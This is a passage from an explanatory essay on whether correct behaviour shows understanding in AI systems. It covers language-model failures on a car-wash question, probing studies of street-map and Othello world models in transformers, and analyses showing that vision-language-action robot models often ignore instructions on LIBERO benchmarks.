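The human result doesn't fully excuse the models' failures. Wunderlich's own results show that 46 of the 53 models did worse than the survey's 71.5%, though he says 48. A careless person would probably get the question right sometimes, so ten wrong answers out of ten suggest a fixed habit of matching short distances with walking. GPT-5 was right in seven runs out of ten, which is close to the human figure, but its answer changed between runs. Each person answered only once, so the survey can't show whether people's answers would change too.

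Wunderlich argues that the models fail because this habit overrides an ability they have. Some of their explanations fit this. Claude Sonnet 4.5, for example, mentioned that the car might need to go through the wash, then chose to walk. But Wunderlich didn't repeat the question with a change that should weaken the habit, such as first asking where the car has to be. Until somebody does, it is only a reasonable guess that the 33 models that always failed have the ability.

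Right answers are just as unreliable. In a first, single run, Perplexity's Sonar correctly chose to drive, but argued that walking burns calories and that producing the food to replace them causes more pollution than a 50-metre drive. In the next ten runs it gave the same argument and chose to walk.

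## Does giving correct directions show that a model has a map of the city?

People who can direct a stranger anywhere in a city usually know how its streets connect. A program might instead have learned which turns tend to follow which, without any record of the streets. In 2024, researchers tested programs trained on routes through Manhattan and concluded that none had a coherent map. In September 2026, another group examined the internal workings of one of the same programs and found an accurate map.

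### Learning Manhattan from directions

In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) asked whether a program trained only to predict the next turn of a taxi ride learns the city's street map. Such a map would be a world model, an internal representation of an environment's states and how actions change them. Here, the states are places and the actions are turns.

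The researchers represented Manhattan as 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. Each training example gave a starting point, a destination and a list of compass directions, such as "north, north, east", with a marker for the end of the ride. The programs were transformers, the type of neural network behind modern chatbots. They never saw a map or any coordinates. The researchers trained them on three kinds of route:

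- The shortest-path set had 2.9 million routes. Vafa and colleagues took pickup and drop-off points from New York taxi records and computed the shortest route between each pair.
- The noisy shortest-path set had 31 million routes, computed in the same way but with invented traffic delays, so that the best route between two points varied.
- The random-walk set had 91 million routes. Each one started at a random intersection and took random turns for between 3 and 100 moves, and the place where it ended became its destination.

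All three models did very well on ordinary tests. Nearly 100% of the turns they predicted were legal, meaning a street led that way. Given new pairs of starting points and destinations, they produced complete, valid routes 96% to 99% of the time. Ninety-seven percent of the routes from the model trained on shortest paths were the shortest possible.

### Why a legal move proves little

Vafa and colleagues show that a program can make legal moves without keeping track of anything. Their example is a game they call cumulative Connect-4, in which two players take turns dropping disks into a grid with seven columns and n rows until the grid is full. A move is legal as long as the chosen column has room.

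Now take a program that ignores the game and picks one of the seven columns at random. Its move is certain to be legal whenever no column is full. Each column can hold anything from 0 to n disks, so there are (n + 1)^7 possible positions, and n^7 of them have no full column. The share of positions where any move is legal is therefore

(n / (n + 1))^7

For a grid with 1,000 rows, this comes to 99.3%. The program gets a nearly perfect score although it has no information about the board. With six rows, as in the ordinary game, the share would be only 34%, so the same test would be much harder to pass by guessing.

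Vafa and colleagues prove that a model whose next moves were exactly right in every situation would also get every longer sequence right. But a model whose next moves are nearly always right may still be far from having a map of the city. Many intersections in Manhattan allow the same turns, so a model that confuses two of them can still name a legal turn.

### Two routes to the same corner

Vafa and colleagues wanted to test more than one move ahead. They treated the city as a finite automaton, which is a list of states with rules for which moves each state allows and where each move leads. Each state pairs the taxi's current intersection with its destination, which is included because a ride may end only there. With 4,580 intersections, there are about 21 million pairs.

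The Myhill-Nerode theorem, a classic result about automata, implies that once duplicate states have been merged, any two states differ in at least one continuation, a sequence of moves that one allows and the other doesn't. For example, the next move alone can't distinguish two street corners that both have exits to the north and east. But if a driver can go north twice from the first corner and reaches the river after one block from the second, the sequence "north, north" distinguishes them.

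This gives two tests. The compression test takes two different routes that lead to the same corner, with the same destination. Since the taxi is now in the same state, the model should allow the same continuations after both routes. The distinction test takes routes that lead to different states, and checks whether the model allows different continuations where it should. It produces two scores:

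- Recall is the share of the truly distinguishing continuations that the model also allows after the first route but not after the second.
- Precision is the share of the continuations that the model treats as distinguishing that really are.

A model needs to pass both tests. The random Connect-4 program allows every continuation in every position, so it would score perfectly on compression, but its distinction recall is zero.

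A language model gives nearly every move some tiny probability, so the researchers had to decide when a model "allows" one. They set the threshold at 1%. These are the scores, where 1 is perfect:

| Training routes | Compression | Distinction precision | Distinction recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest paths | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.20 |
| Noisy shortest paths | 0.05 | 0.37 | 0.24 |
| Random walks | 0.50 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

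The random-walk model could tell different places apart but failed the compression test half the time, though that test is very strict. For each pair of routes, the researchers sampled 30 continuations after the first, and the pair failed if the model gave any move in them a probability below 1% after the second. If each continuation had an independent 2.3% chance of containing such a move, half of the pairs would fail. The scores also depend on the threshold, and no threshold gave a perfect result. With a threshold of one in ten thousand, the model scored 0.79 for compression and at least 0.97 on both distinction measures. At one in a million, its compression score rose to 0.99, but its distinction recall fell to 0.11.

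### Impossible streets and sudden detours

Vafa and colleagues tried to draw the map that each model's directions implied. They asked each model for routes between 6,400 random pairs of intersections and wrote a program to work out which streets those routes would require. The program used real streets wherever it could and added a false one only when the model took a turn that didn't exist.

Even the map drawn from the random-walk model's routes looked little like Manhattan. Some streets were labelled northwest but led east, and others would have needed flyovers to pass above the streets between their ends. To test whether the model might have the right map and just make occasional errors, the researchers added random errors to correct routes at the same rate as the model's. The map drawn from these routes was much closer to the real one, so random errors couldn't explain the strange streets.

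They also forced the models to take detours. At each step, with a fixed probability, they replaced the model's chosen turn with another legal one, always leaving enough moves to reach the destination. The table shows the percentage of rides that were still valid when the replacement turns were chosen at random.

| Training routes | No detours | 1% of turns | 10% | 50% | 75% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
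| Shortest paths | 99% | 69% | 8% | 0% | 0% |
| Noisy shortest paths | 96% | 52% | 3% | 0% | 0% |
| Random walks | 99% | 99% | 100% | 97% | 74% |

The first two models' success rates collapsed when only one turn in ten was a detour. A driver with a map would plan a new route. The random-walk model coped well until detours made up most of the ride. When the researchers used the legal turn to which the model gave the lowest probability for each detour, its success rate at the 75% detour setting fell to 51%.

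Vafa and colleagues concluded that the models were "very far from recovering the true street map of New York City". All of the evidence on the two shortest-path models supports this. The evidence is mixed for the random-walk model, which scored almost perfectly on distinction and handled moderate detours. These tests also measure only the directions a model gives, and a person with a perfect map will also give directions that make no sense if she loses track of where she is.

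### Reading a network and changing it

Researchers can examine the network's activations, the numbers it computes between receiving a route and predicting a turn, to tell whether its map is wrong or it has lost track of its position on a correct map. They had already developed the main methods for this on a board game.

In Othello, players place discs on an eight-by-eight board and flip any of the opponent's discs that they enclose. Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a small transformer called Othello-GPT on 20 million games of random legal moves. The training data contained only the names of the squares played, such as "A4", not the board or the rules. The model's top prediction was an illegal move 0.01% of the time. When the researchers left out all games that began with a particular one of the four possible opening moves, the error rate rose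 only to 0.02%, so the network hadn't simply memorised games.

To test whether the network kept track of the board, the researchers used a probe, a small separate program that learns to predict some fact from a network's activations. This probe predicted whether each square was empty, black or white. At the layer where it did best (a layer is one of the network's successive stages of processing), it got about 1.7% of squares wrong. The same kind of probe got about 26% wrong when applied to a network with random settings.

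That comparison matters because a probe can succeed on information that was already obvious in the input. In *How High Is 0.6?*, Garg (2026) proposes a blind baseline for probes, comparing each one with a "floor", the best score anyone can get from simple features of the input. For Othello, a program that noted who had played on each square, but never worked out which discs had flipped, got about 80% of squares right. A linear probe for black and white got only 74.5%, so its score is no evidence that the network tracks flips. The floor also undermines an earlier suggestion that larger models might form a map of New York. Researchers had used a probe to predict the locations of places in the city from the activations of Meta's Llama-2. For the largest model, the probe explained 36% of the variation in location, but the spelling of the places' names alone explained 33%.

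The Othello result passes this check when the probe classifies each disc as belonging to the player about to move or to the opponent, rather than as black or white. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found that the network records discs this way, and that a linear probe using this coding read up to 99.6% of squares correctly. Garg got a similar result, far above the baseline.

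Even an excellent probe shows only that the information is present in the network's activations, and the network may not use it. To test for use, researchers make a causal intervention: they change the activations and check whether the output changes as predicted. Li and colleagues altered the activations so that the probe's output showed one disc flipped, then compared the network's predictions with the legal moves on the altered board. The predictions would have averaged 2.68 errors if the edit had had no effect, but they averaged 0.12. The edits worked even for boards that no legal game could produce, where the average was 0.06.

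The internal evidence fits Othello-GPT's behaviour well. On Vafa and colleagues' tests, it scored 0.98 for compression, 0.99 for distinction precision and 1.00 for recall. A version trained on championship games scored 0.00 for compression, and its games broke down when the researchers introduced detours.

Nanda and colleagues also found a limit to this explanation. Late in a game, the network often computed the legal moves before the layer where the full board became readable. It may have a simpler method for positions with few empty squares, alongside its representation of the board.

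### The map inside the random-walk model

In *World Modeling in Transformers*, Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026) applied these methods to the random-walk model from the taxi study. They first looked for a representation of each intersection by averaging the model's activations over many visits to it. This gave each intersection its own pattern, or code. They then matched the model's activations at each step of new rides to the nearest code. For 99.6% of the intersections, this identified the taxi's position correctly at least 90% of the time.

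To test whether the model used these codes, the researchers "teleported" the taxi by subtracting the code for its intersection and adding the code for another. For example, if the taxi is one block south of its destination, the correct move is north. If the edit places it one block east of the destination, a model that uses its record of the taxi's position should choose west. In 200 such cases, the model chose the move that fitted the new position 93% of the time. It never did so without the edit, and it did so 8% of the time when the researchers used the codes of random intersections.

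A map shows how places connect as well as which places exist. In the street-steering test, the researchers inserted the code for an intersection, gave the model a move, and checked which of the 4,516 intersection codes grew most. The code for the correct next intersection grew most for 76.6% of the 8,934 streets tested and was among the top five for 93.3%. The researchers also trained probes to predict where each legal move would lead, including moves the taxi didn't take. At intersections left out of their training, the probes were right 89.2% of the time, compared with 0.03% for probes trained on shuffled answers.

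The model also had what Beckmann and colleagues call a goal compass, a pattern of activity that encodes the direction from the taxi to its destination. When they set the compass to a chosen direction, the taxi followed it over the next twelve moves, typically straying by about 18 degrees. When they removed the compass, the taxi still kept to real streets, with at least 99.5% of its moves legal. But on rides that began 18 to 32 moves from the destination, its chance of arriving fell from 94% to 23%. Following streets and heading for a destination are therefore partly separate abilities in this model, and a test of legal turns measures only the first.

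### How a model with a good map gets lost

Beckmann and colleagues repeated the test behind the strange map, which they call the stress test, using random pairs of intersections. The model made an illegal move on 8.5% of rides. In the detour test, which forced the model to take the least likely legal turn 75% of the time, it did so on 25.6% of rides.

They trace most of these failures to the way the model stores its codes. The model represents thousands of intersections, but nearly all of the variation between their codes fits into 244 dimensions. In that space, only 244 codes could be at right angles to one another, and so completely separate. The rest have to overlap, and the average angle between a code and its nearest neighbour is 48 degrees. This works while the signal for the taxi's true position is strong. When that signal weakens, background activity can make another intersection's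 code stronger than the right one, and the model may then choose a turn that exists at that intersection but not where the taxi is.

Most of these errors do no harm. Intersections that allow the same turns tend to have similar codes, so when the model confuses two intersections, the same moves are usually legal at both. The model also uses its record of several recent positions, which often corrects the error within a few moves.

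The stress test makes serious slips more likely because it takes the model far outside its training. The destinations were typically 32 moves away, compared with 9 in training. Because its training routes wandered, the model had also learned to wander, so it was often still far from its destination late in the ride. Situations at least 60 moves into a ride and 20 moves from the destination made up 0.1% of those in ordinary rides but 5.4% of those in the stress test. In 57.4% of the rides that ended in an illegal move, the model made that move in one of these situations.

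Detours have a similar effect. A single forced turn disturbed the model's record of its position no more than one the model generated itself. But the least likely turn almost always leads away from the destination, so forcing many of them lengthens the trip and keeps the taxi far from its goal.

Beckmann and colleagues reach a similar conclusion about compression. They examined 146 pairs of routes, of which 94 failed the test, and in every pair the model's activations correctly showed that both routes had reached the same intersection. The failures arose later, in the long continuations. When they kept the routes the same and only moved the destination further away, the compression score fell from 0.98 to 0.17. The test was designed to show whether the model recognised an intersection, but it mostly measured whether the model could keep track of its position over a long route.

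If a weak position signal causes the failures, strengthening it should reduce them. The researchers added the code for the taxi's true position after every move. The share of rides without an illegal move rose from 91.5% to 97.3% in the stress test, the share of successful detour rides rose from 63.1% to 71.9%, and the compression score rose from 0.52 to 0.69. This supports the diagnosis, but the detour improvement is modest and more than a quarter of those rides still failed. Either the edit is a crude way to strengthen the signal, or the weak signal is only part of the problem.

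### Which study is right about the random-walk model?

The two studies disagree less than their conclusions suggest, because they use "world model" in different senses. Vafa and colleagues define a model as having recovered the map if it allows exactly the sequences of moves that the real city allows. By that definition, a model that takes illegal turns hasn't recovered the map, whatever its activations contain. Beckmann and colleagues ask whether the model contains an accurate representation of the streets and uses it to choose its turns, and the answer is largely yes.

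Vafa and colleagues went beyond their definition when they described the model's underlying map as incoherent. The check that had seemed to justify this description ruled out only random errors. When a model loses track of its position, its errors cluster on long rides, and the wrong turns it takes often exist at some other intersection. Such errors could produce a much stranger map than the same number of random ones. Vafa and colleagues counted about 20% of the model's rides as invalid, but Beckmann and colleagues found an illegal move on only 8.5%. The other invalid rides presumably kept to real streets but ended in the wrong place or ran out of moves.

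Someone who needs reliable routes is still right to distrust this model. It went wrong on about one in twelve rides between random points, and an accurate internal map doesn't help a passenger who ends up in a dead end. The repair wouldn't help much in practice either, because it requires something else to track the taxi's true position on a real map, and anyone who has that could use an ordinary route planner.

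The diagnosis matters more to someone who wants to improve the model. If the map were wrong, the model would need to relearn the streets. Since the map is mostly right, Beckmann and colleagues suggest training it on more rides that are still far from their destination after many moves. The model has learned the layout of Manhattan but can't reliably use it on long rides, so it understands the city only partly.

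### The other trained models

Beckmann and colleagues ran the same measurements on the two shortest-path models and on two smaller random-walk models that another group had trained. The last model in the table also learned to predict its own next internal state. The first column gives the share of intersections whose codes identified the taxi's position at least 90% of the time, and the second gives the share where teleportation worked in most cases.

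| Training routes | Intersections decoded | Teleportation works | Next intersection predicted by probe | Stress rides with no illegal move | Detour rides that succeed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest paths | 12.7% | 14.9% | 23.5% | 71.7% | 0.0% |
| Noisy shortest paths | 17.1% | 16.9% | 12.2% | 74.7% | 0.2% |
| Random walks, large | 99.6% | 94.0% | 89.2% | 91.5% | 63.1% |
| Random walks, small | 99.7% | 88.5% | 81.9% | 96.7% | 77.5% |
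| Random walks, small, extra training goal | 99.9% | 87.1% | 94.8% | 97.3% | 78.5% |

The finding of a faithful map therefore extends to other models trained on random walks, but not to the models trained on shortest paths. The original conclusion still holds for the model that gave the shortest possible route 97% of the time, and for others trained the same way: they show little sign of a usable map. Correct directions are therefore poor evidence of a map, at least on trips like those in the training data.

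The shortest-path model could probably give correct directions without a map because its task required less knowledge of the streets. Any stretch of a shortest route is itself a shortest route, so a new trip may share long stretches with routes in the training data. Both shortest-path models also tracked the direction of the destination, only slightly less accurately than the random-walk model did. Together, familiar stretches and a sense of direction could be enough for many trips, as long as no detour forced the model off its usual routes. A random walk, by contrast, can leave an intersection by any of its streets, so predicting one requires learning which turns exist at almost every intersection.

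The low figures for the shortest-path models depend partly on how researchers read the models. A trained probe identified the current intersection in the first of these models with 92.3% accuracy, close to the 91% that Vafa and colleagues had reported, so the model contained much of the information about the taxi's position. But when Beckmann and colleagues used the probe's patterns to change that information, as if teleporting the taxi, the model made the intended move in only 20.5% of cases.

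### What internal evidence can't do alone

Internal measurements of a model's map don't show how often the model will go wrong. On these measurements, the large random-walk model was about as good as the two small ones, and it did best on teleportation. Yet in the stress test it lost its place about three times as often as one small model and six times as often as the other. This may be partly because the small models had gone through the training routes six times and the large one only once.

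A failed internal test can also mislead, for the same reasons as a failed exam. As one small model trained, its top-five score on street steering fell from 59.3% to 32.2%, while the probe's accuracy at predicting the next intersection rose from 72.4% to 82.6% and the model got better at navigating. Beckmann and colleagues suspect that the steering test had become less suitable, because it supplies only one earlier position and the model normally draws on several. They treat success on the test as good evidence that a model represents the streets, but don't treat failure as evidence that it doesn't.

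These methods also need access to the network's activations and a correct answer to compare them with. In Manhattan, the researchers could list every intersection and check every street. Nobody has a comparable list of what a general-purpose chatbot might represent about medicine or law, so it is hard to know what to train a probe to find. Beckmann and colleagues leave open what else a model would need in an environment where the possible states can't be listed and the same action doesn't always have the same result.

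## Has a robot arm that completes its task understood the instruction?

A robot that fetches the right cup has connected the word "cup" to an object, which a chatbot doesn't have to do. But a correct action can be as misleading as a correct answer. The taxi models trained on shortest paths gave good directions on familiar trips but showed little sign of having a usable map. Similarly, a robot arm tested in familiar scenes may complete its task while making little use of the instruction.

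### Learning from demonstrations

A vision-language-action model, or VLA, turns camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. Developers usually start with a model already trained on images and text, then train it further on demonstrations. Each demonstration records the camera images, the instruction, and the movements that completed the task.

Two of the best-known VLAs, Physical Intelligence's π0.5 and NVIDIA's GR00T, learn by a method called flow matching. The training program mixes the demonstrated movement a with random noise a₀, and the model has to predict the difference between them:

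penalty = |prediction − (a − a₀)|²

To act, the model starts from pure noise and follows its own predictions until it arrives at a movement. In training, the penalty depends only on how well the model predicts the movement. If the picture alone is enough to predict it, a model that ignores the words does as well as one that uses them.

Researchers often test VLAs on LIBERO, a benchmark that Bo Liu and colleagues introduced in 2023. A simulated arm has to complete 40 household tasks, such as putting a bowl on a stove. The tasks come in four suites of ten, called Spatial, Object, Goal and Long. In the usual test, the robot gets 50 attempts at each task, and the simulator checks whether the objects end up where they should. The released version of π0.5 succeeds in 96.9% of attempts.

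In *LIBERO-PRO* (2025), Zhou, Xu and colleagues point out that the test tasks have the same instructions, objects, backgrounds and goals as the training tasks. Only the objects' starting positions differ, by amounts too small to notice. A high score therefore shows that the robot can repeat what it practised.

### What the scene gives away

Suppose a cook works in several kitchens, and customers in each one only ever order one dish. The cook could serve everyone correctly without listening to a single order. Lian, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *LangForce*, argue that most robot training data has this form, because people record the same task over and over in one scene. They express the consequence as a limit on information:

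I(instruction; action | scene) ≤ H(instruction | scene)

The left side is how much information the instruction and the action share, given the scene. The right side is the uncertainty about the instruction that remains once the scene is known. If each scene has only one task, this uncertainty is zero, so the instruction adds no information. If a scene has ten equally likely tasks, the uncertainty is log₂ 10, or about 3.3 bits.

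To measure the effect, Lian and colleagues trained blind baselines, which are VLAs that never see the instructions, on LIBERO and on 24 tasks from RoboCasa, another simulated benchmark. The last column of the table gives the likelihood ratio of a success, which is the success rate of a robot that receives the instruction divided by the success rate of one that can't.

| Tasks | With instructions | Without instructions | Ratio |
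|---|---|---|---|
| LIBERO Spatial | 97.8% | 90.2% | 1.08 |
| LIBERO Object | 98.8% | 99.6% | 0.99 |
| LIBERO Long | 92.0% | 86.0% | 1.07 |
| LIBERO Goal | 97.4% | 9.8% | 9.9 |
| RoboCasa | 47.8% | 44.6% | 1.07 |

On four of the five sets of tasks, success is almost no evidence that the robot used the instruction. Goal is the exception because its ten tasks all take place in the same scene. A robot that can't read the instruction has to guess among them, and its 9.8% success rate is almost exactly the 10% expected from guessing.

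In *When Vision Overrides Language*, Fang, Feng and colleagues (2026) instead took VLAs that had been trained with instructions and left the instruction blank during the test. Average success on LIBERO fell from 97.1% to 69.1% for OpenVLA-OFT, from 96.9% to 51.7% for π0.5, and from 94.2% to 18.5% for π0.5's predecessor, π0. Lian's experiment measures how much of the test any model could pass without instructions, while this one measures how much a particular model depends on them. π0 evidently depended on having some text, though a blank instruction may also have disrupted the model because it was an unfamiliar input.

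In *LIBERO-Plus*, Fei, Wang and colleagues (2025) ran the same blank-instruction test on OpenVLA-OFT as Fang and colleagues. Both studies found that the model's success on the Object suite hardly changed. But Fei and colleagues report a large drop only on Long, whereas Fang and colleagues found 85.0% success on Long and 10.0% on Goal. Fang and colleagues' result is easier to believe because it matches the blind baseline.

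### Changing the scene or the request

A robot can fail an altered test for reasons unrelated to language. LIBERO-Plus varies the camera angle, the arm's starting pose, the lighting, the wording and other features, mostly without changing what the robot has to achieve. It found that modest changes can cut the success rate from 95% to below 30%. Only changes to the camera angle or the arm's starting pose caused drops that large in most models. π0's success rate, for example, fell from 94.2% to 15.8% with a new camera angle and to 6.6% with a new starting pose, but only to 61.0% with reworded instructions. The first two results show that vision and control are fragile, but they are weak evidence of whether the robot understood the request.

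Rewording is a nuisance change, so a robot can also cope with it by ignoring the words. Fei and colleagues therefore tried counterfactual changes, such as asking for tomato sauce instead of alphabet soup in the same scene. Success fell almost to zero, and the robots tended to carry out the original task.

In LIBERO-PRO, Zhou and colleagues moved the objects or changed the task, and models that had scored over 90% on LIBERO fell to as low as 0.0%. In separate demonstrations, a robot asked to pick up salad dressing grasped the soup that had replaced it, and when the dressing was missing, it grasped at empty air. It still reached for the dressing when the instruction was "fdsgfdsgsd" or "xxx".

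Some of these results need correcting. Chen, Hou and colleagues (2026) report in *When Instructions Retrieve Trajectories* that the benchmark's released code took the instruction from a file name, so the robot still received the original instruction when the simulator was scoring it on a new task. The benchmark's maintainers have acknowledged the fault, which affected the new-task and rewording tests but not the tests that moved the objects.

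Chen and colleagues corrected the code and ran π0.5 again. Averaged over the four suites, it completed about 26% of the new tasks and 27% of those with swapped positions, compared with 96% of the originals. To check that the new tasks were possible, the team wrote a simple program that read the instruction and was given the exact position of every object. It completed 90 of 100 attempts at the new Object tasks, while π0.5 completed 11%. So the robots do far worse when the required action changes, but a collapse to zero on new tasks isn't a reliable finding for π0.5. The fault may also have affected the nonsense-instruction demonstration, if that used the same code, but the blank-instruction tests make that result plausible anyway.

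Fang and colleagues built a separate test, LIBERO-CF, with 50 new tasks that can be done in LIBERO's scenes. In some, the instruction names an object that had only been part of the background. They recorded how often the gripper touched the requested object, how often the robot completed the new task, and how often it completed the scene's original task instead.

| Model | Touched requested object | Completed new task | Completed original task |
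|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 4.7% | 0.4% | 78.6% |
| π0 | 28.8% | 9.6% | 45.0% |
| π0.5 | 30.8% | 13.2% | 60.9% |

The last column shows that the robots were capable of completing a task, so clumsiness can't be the main explanation. Removing the original task's object raised π0.5's success on one suite from 24.4% to 54.4%. Part of that gain may come from having fewer objects to choose from, but the gain also suggests that the familiar object had been drawing the arm away from the right one.

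### The instruction selects a familiar movement

Robots that do the old task when given a new one appear to be ignoring language. That can't be the whole explanation, since a robot that ignored language would fail about nine in ten of the ordinary Goal tasks. Chen and colleagues therefore looked at what π0.5 did when they altered a request or a scene. A person watched 381 attempts (including successes) and classified each one:

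- In 200 attempts (52%), the robot repeated the original task.
- In 59 (15%), it performed a different task from its training.
- In 5 (1%), it combined parts of familiar tasks.
- In 101 (27%), it did what the change required, or nearly did.
- In 16 (4%), it did nothing coherent.

A second person labelled 117 of the attempts and agreed 91% of the time on whether the robot was repeating something familiar. The overall figures make the robot look slightly better than it is, because two of the changes were so mild that a familiar movement could still be right. Excluding those two changes, the robot repeated a familiar movement in 87% of 291 attempts.

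The 59 attempts at a different task are the most informative. Of these, 44 came from the Goal suite, where ten tasks share one scene. When the researchers changed several parts of a Goal instruction at once, the robot performed another task from its training in 21 of 30 attempts. A robot that ignored the words would not have switched, so the new wording affected which movement the robot made, but it made the wrong one. In the other three suites, where a scene usually has only one familiar task, the robot switched tasks in only 15 of 261 attempts.

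When Chen and colleagues moved the target by 10 centimetres, π0.5 generally followed it, so it wasn't just replaying a fixed movement. They then swapped the requested object with another one and shifted the replacement 10 centimetres from the usual place. In all nine attempts, the arm reached for the replacement instead of the requested object, and tracked it accurately to its new position. The robot used vision to guide its hand, but not to check which object the instruction named.

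Chen and colleagues call this failure instruction-action binding. In an idealised version, the robot works from a lookup table, much like Block's conversation machine. It finds the training instruction most similar to the new one and performs the matching movement, using its cameras to make small adjustments.

They also looked inside the network, much as researchers had done with the Othello and taxi models. For 45 attempts in which the robot performed another familiar task, they compared its internal state with the states produced by the ten training instructions in the same scene. In 34 cases, the closest match was the instruction for the task the robot performed. Comparing only the wording of the instructions identified that task in 22 cases. In another test, they replaced the internal state throughout an attempt with one from another task. The arm finished nearer to that task's object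 in 109 of 200 attempts, compared with none of 200 without the replacement. It never completed the other task, but the replacement had also cut off the model's current view of the scene.

*Unmasking the Illusion of Embodied Reasoning in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) gives an example of words triggering the wrong movement. The robot has to grasp one of two objects, placed one above the other, and the instruction identifies the object by either position or colour. During training, "red" went with a downward movement, but in the test the red object was at the top. GR00T-N1.6 grasped the right object every time when the instruction named a position, but only 5% of the time for "red" and 5% for "blue".

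Two models can fail the same test for nearly opposite reasons. If a robot ignored the colour word but always grasped one of the two objects, its success rates for "red" and "blue" would add up to 100%, because it would make the same choices whichever word it received. GR00T's rates add up to 10%, so the word had a strong effect but sent the arm the wrong way. The rates for π0.5 were 70% and 35%, close to what a robot that ignored the word would get, although π0.5 also often stopped before reaching anything.

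Fang and colleagues also found that the instruction had some influence, even where the scene dominated. They ran each model with and without the instruction and exaggerated the difference:

new action = action without instruction + ω × (action with instruction − action without instruction)

Setting ω above 1 strengthens the effect of the words. The more effective version of this method used a separately trained model to predict the action without the instruction, and it raised π0.5's success on LIBERO-CF from 13.2% to 21.7%. So some of the right information had already been influencing the robot's movements, but too weakly. π0.5 still failed most of the new tasks.

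Familiar movements also persist when objects change in ways that call for different handling. Xu (2026), in *Do VLAs Understand and Adapt to the Objects They Handle*, made containers heavier, as if they were full, and signalled this in the instruction or the picture. One mug's weight rose from 16.5 to 186.1 grams. The VLAs succeeded less often with the heavier containers, and three of the six lifted them in much the same way as before. The other three changed their movements, but in response to the new words or pixels rather than the weight, and none lifted heavier objects more slowly, as people do. LIBERO gives all its objects the same density, so training on it had never required the robots to tell a full mug from an empty one.

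### More demonstrations or more varied ones

If narrow demonstrations cause the problem, more demonstrations of the same kind shouldn't help, but more varied ones should. Chen and colleagues tested both predictions. When they trained π0.5 on all of LIBERO's demonstrations instead of a quarter of them, its success rate on swapped positions and new tasks was still at least 34 percentage points lower than on the original tasks.

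They then mirrored or shifted the scene to create demonstrations in which the same instruction required a different movement, and trained the model on each original together with its altered version. Average success rose from 36% to 59% with swapped positions and from 21% to 28% with new tasks.

An experiment on a real robot arm tested whether more varied demonstrations help when their number stays the same. One model learned from 400 demonstrations in a single layout, and another from 400 spread over four layouts. When the researchers put the objects in positions that neither model had seen, the first succeeded in 3 of 40 attempts and the second in 30. A third model, trained on matched pairs from different layouts, succeeded in 35. All three did almost perfectly when the researchers only reworded the instruction, so that test alone would not have shown the difference.

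The robots learned only the distinctions that the new data required. When the instruction named a new destination for the bowl, π0.5 put it in its old place in 29 of 30 attempts before the extra training and 3 of 30 after. But when the instruction named a different object, the retrained model still usually picked up the bowl. Every instruction in that suite had mentioned the same black bowl, so the model could learn the tasks without relying on the object's name.

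### Using a reasoning model to control the arm

Another approach starts with a general model that can already follow instructions and trains it to move a robot. Tang, Zhang and colleagues did this with Qwen3.8-27B, a model whose weights anyone can download, in *Training Reasoning Models in Simulation to Natively Use Real Robots* (November 2026). At each step, the model receives the camera images and the arm's position, reasons in writing, and outputs where the gripper should go next. Ordinary control software moves the arm there, and the cycle repeats with new images.

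The researchers used no demonstrations. They trained the model by reinforcement learning, which means that it practised in simulation and received a reward of 1 for completing a task and 0 for failing. It made eight attempts from each starting position, and the training program scored each attempt against the others:

advantage = (reward − average reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

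If two of eight attempts succeed, the training makes the reasoning and movements in those two more likely and those in the other six less likely. If all eight fail, there is nothing to compare, so the model learns nothing. The untrained model completed only 1.6% of LIBERO tasks, so the researchers began with three suites and added the fourth, Long, once the model had started to succeed on it. By then it was completing 39.0% of the Long tasks without having practised them, up from 0.4%.

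Tang and colleagues' model had a final success rate of 74.4% on ordinary LIBERO tasks, well below π0.5's 96.9%. But they report that when a new task in a familiar scene required a different action, their model succeeded in 57.4% of attempts and π0.5 in 0.75%.

But they didn't test π0.5 themselves. The 0.75% is an average of figures from the first version of the LIBERO-PRO paper, and the code fault that Chen and colleagues found probably explains most of that low score. If so, π0.5 was told to do one task and scored on another. Tang's model must have received the new instructions, since it could hardly have completed so many of the new tasks otherwise. The table therefore includes the averages from Chen's corrected tests.

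| Change | π0.5, as quoted by Tang | π0.5, as tested by Chen | Tang's model |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96.9% | 96.3% | 74.4% |
| Reworded instruction | 95.8% | 95.6% | 73.3% |
| Restyled objects | 96.0% | 87.0% | 60.2% |
| Swapped positions | 20.8% | 27.1% | 57.5% |
| New task, familiar scene | 0.75% | 25.6% | 57.4% |

The gap on new tasks is still large, at about 32 points instead of 57. The reasoning model kept 77% of its ordinary success rate when the task changed, while π0.5 kept 27%. A tester who used only ordinary LIBERO tasks would have ranked the two models in the opposite order.

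It isn't clear which difference between the models matters most. Reinforcement learning alone is an unlikely explanation, because Chen and colleagues also used it to train a version of π0.5, and success on swapped positions and new tasks changed by less than 4 points. Tang and colleagues suggest that their model kept the original Qwen model's ability to read an instruction and a scene, and learned to act on what it read. Written reasoning does help, because the model's success on LIBERO fell to 21.9% when they cut its reasoning to about a quarter. But that experiment used ordinary tasks, so it doesn't show whether reasoning made the model better at following new instructions.

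### Knowing what to do and being able to do it

Tang and colleagues also ran OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on LIBERO with the same images and controls, without training it on these tasks. It succeeded in 80.6% of attempts at its highest reasoning setting and 49.3% at medium. On the Spatial suite, its success rate fell from 82.6% at the highest setting to 26.0% at medium, so testing only at medium would have badly underrated it. They report that systems built on Astra have also beaten the best earlier robot models on two benchmarks, RoboDojo and RoboLab.

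General models have the opposite weakness from VLAs. The untrained Qwen model's score of 1.6% is very weak evidence that it couldn't understand "put the bowl on the plate", because it also had to judge distances from pictures and steer a gripper. On a real two-armed robot not used in training, the same model failed all 30 attempts at picking up objects and aligning blocks. After training in simulation, it succeeded in 18 of 30.

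Many of the remaining failures come from execution or from limits set by the test. Changing the arm's starting pose lowered Tang's model's score on LIBERO-Plus by 36.5 points, more than any other change. On LIBERO's Long suite, a third of its attempts ended because it reached the limit on text. On RoboLab, it was slightly ahead of NVIDIA's Cosmos3-Nano-Policy overall, but it succeeded in only 13.2% of attempts at the most complex tasks, compared with 25.3% for NVIDIA's model.

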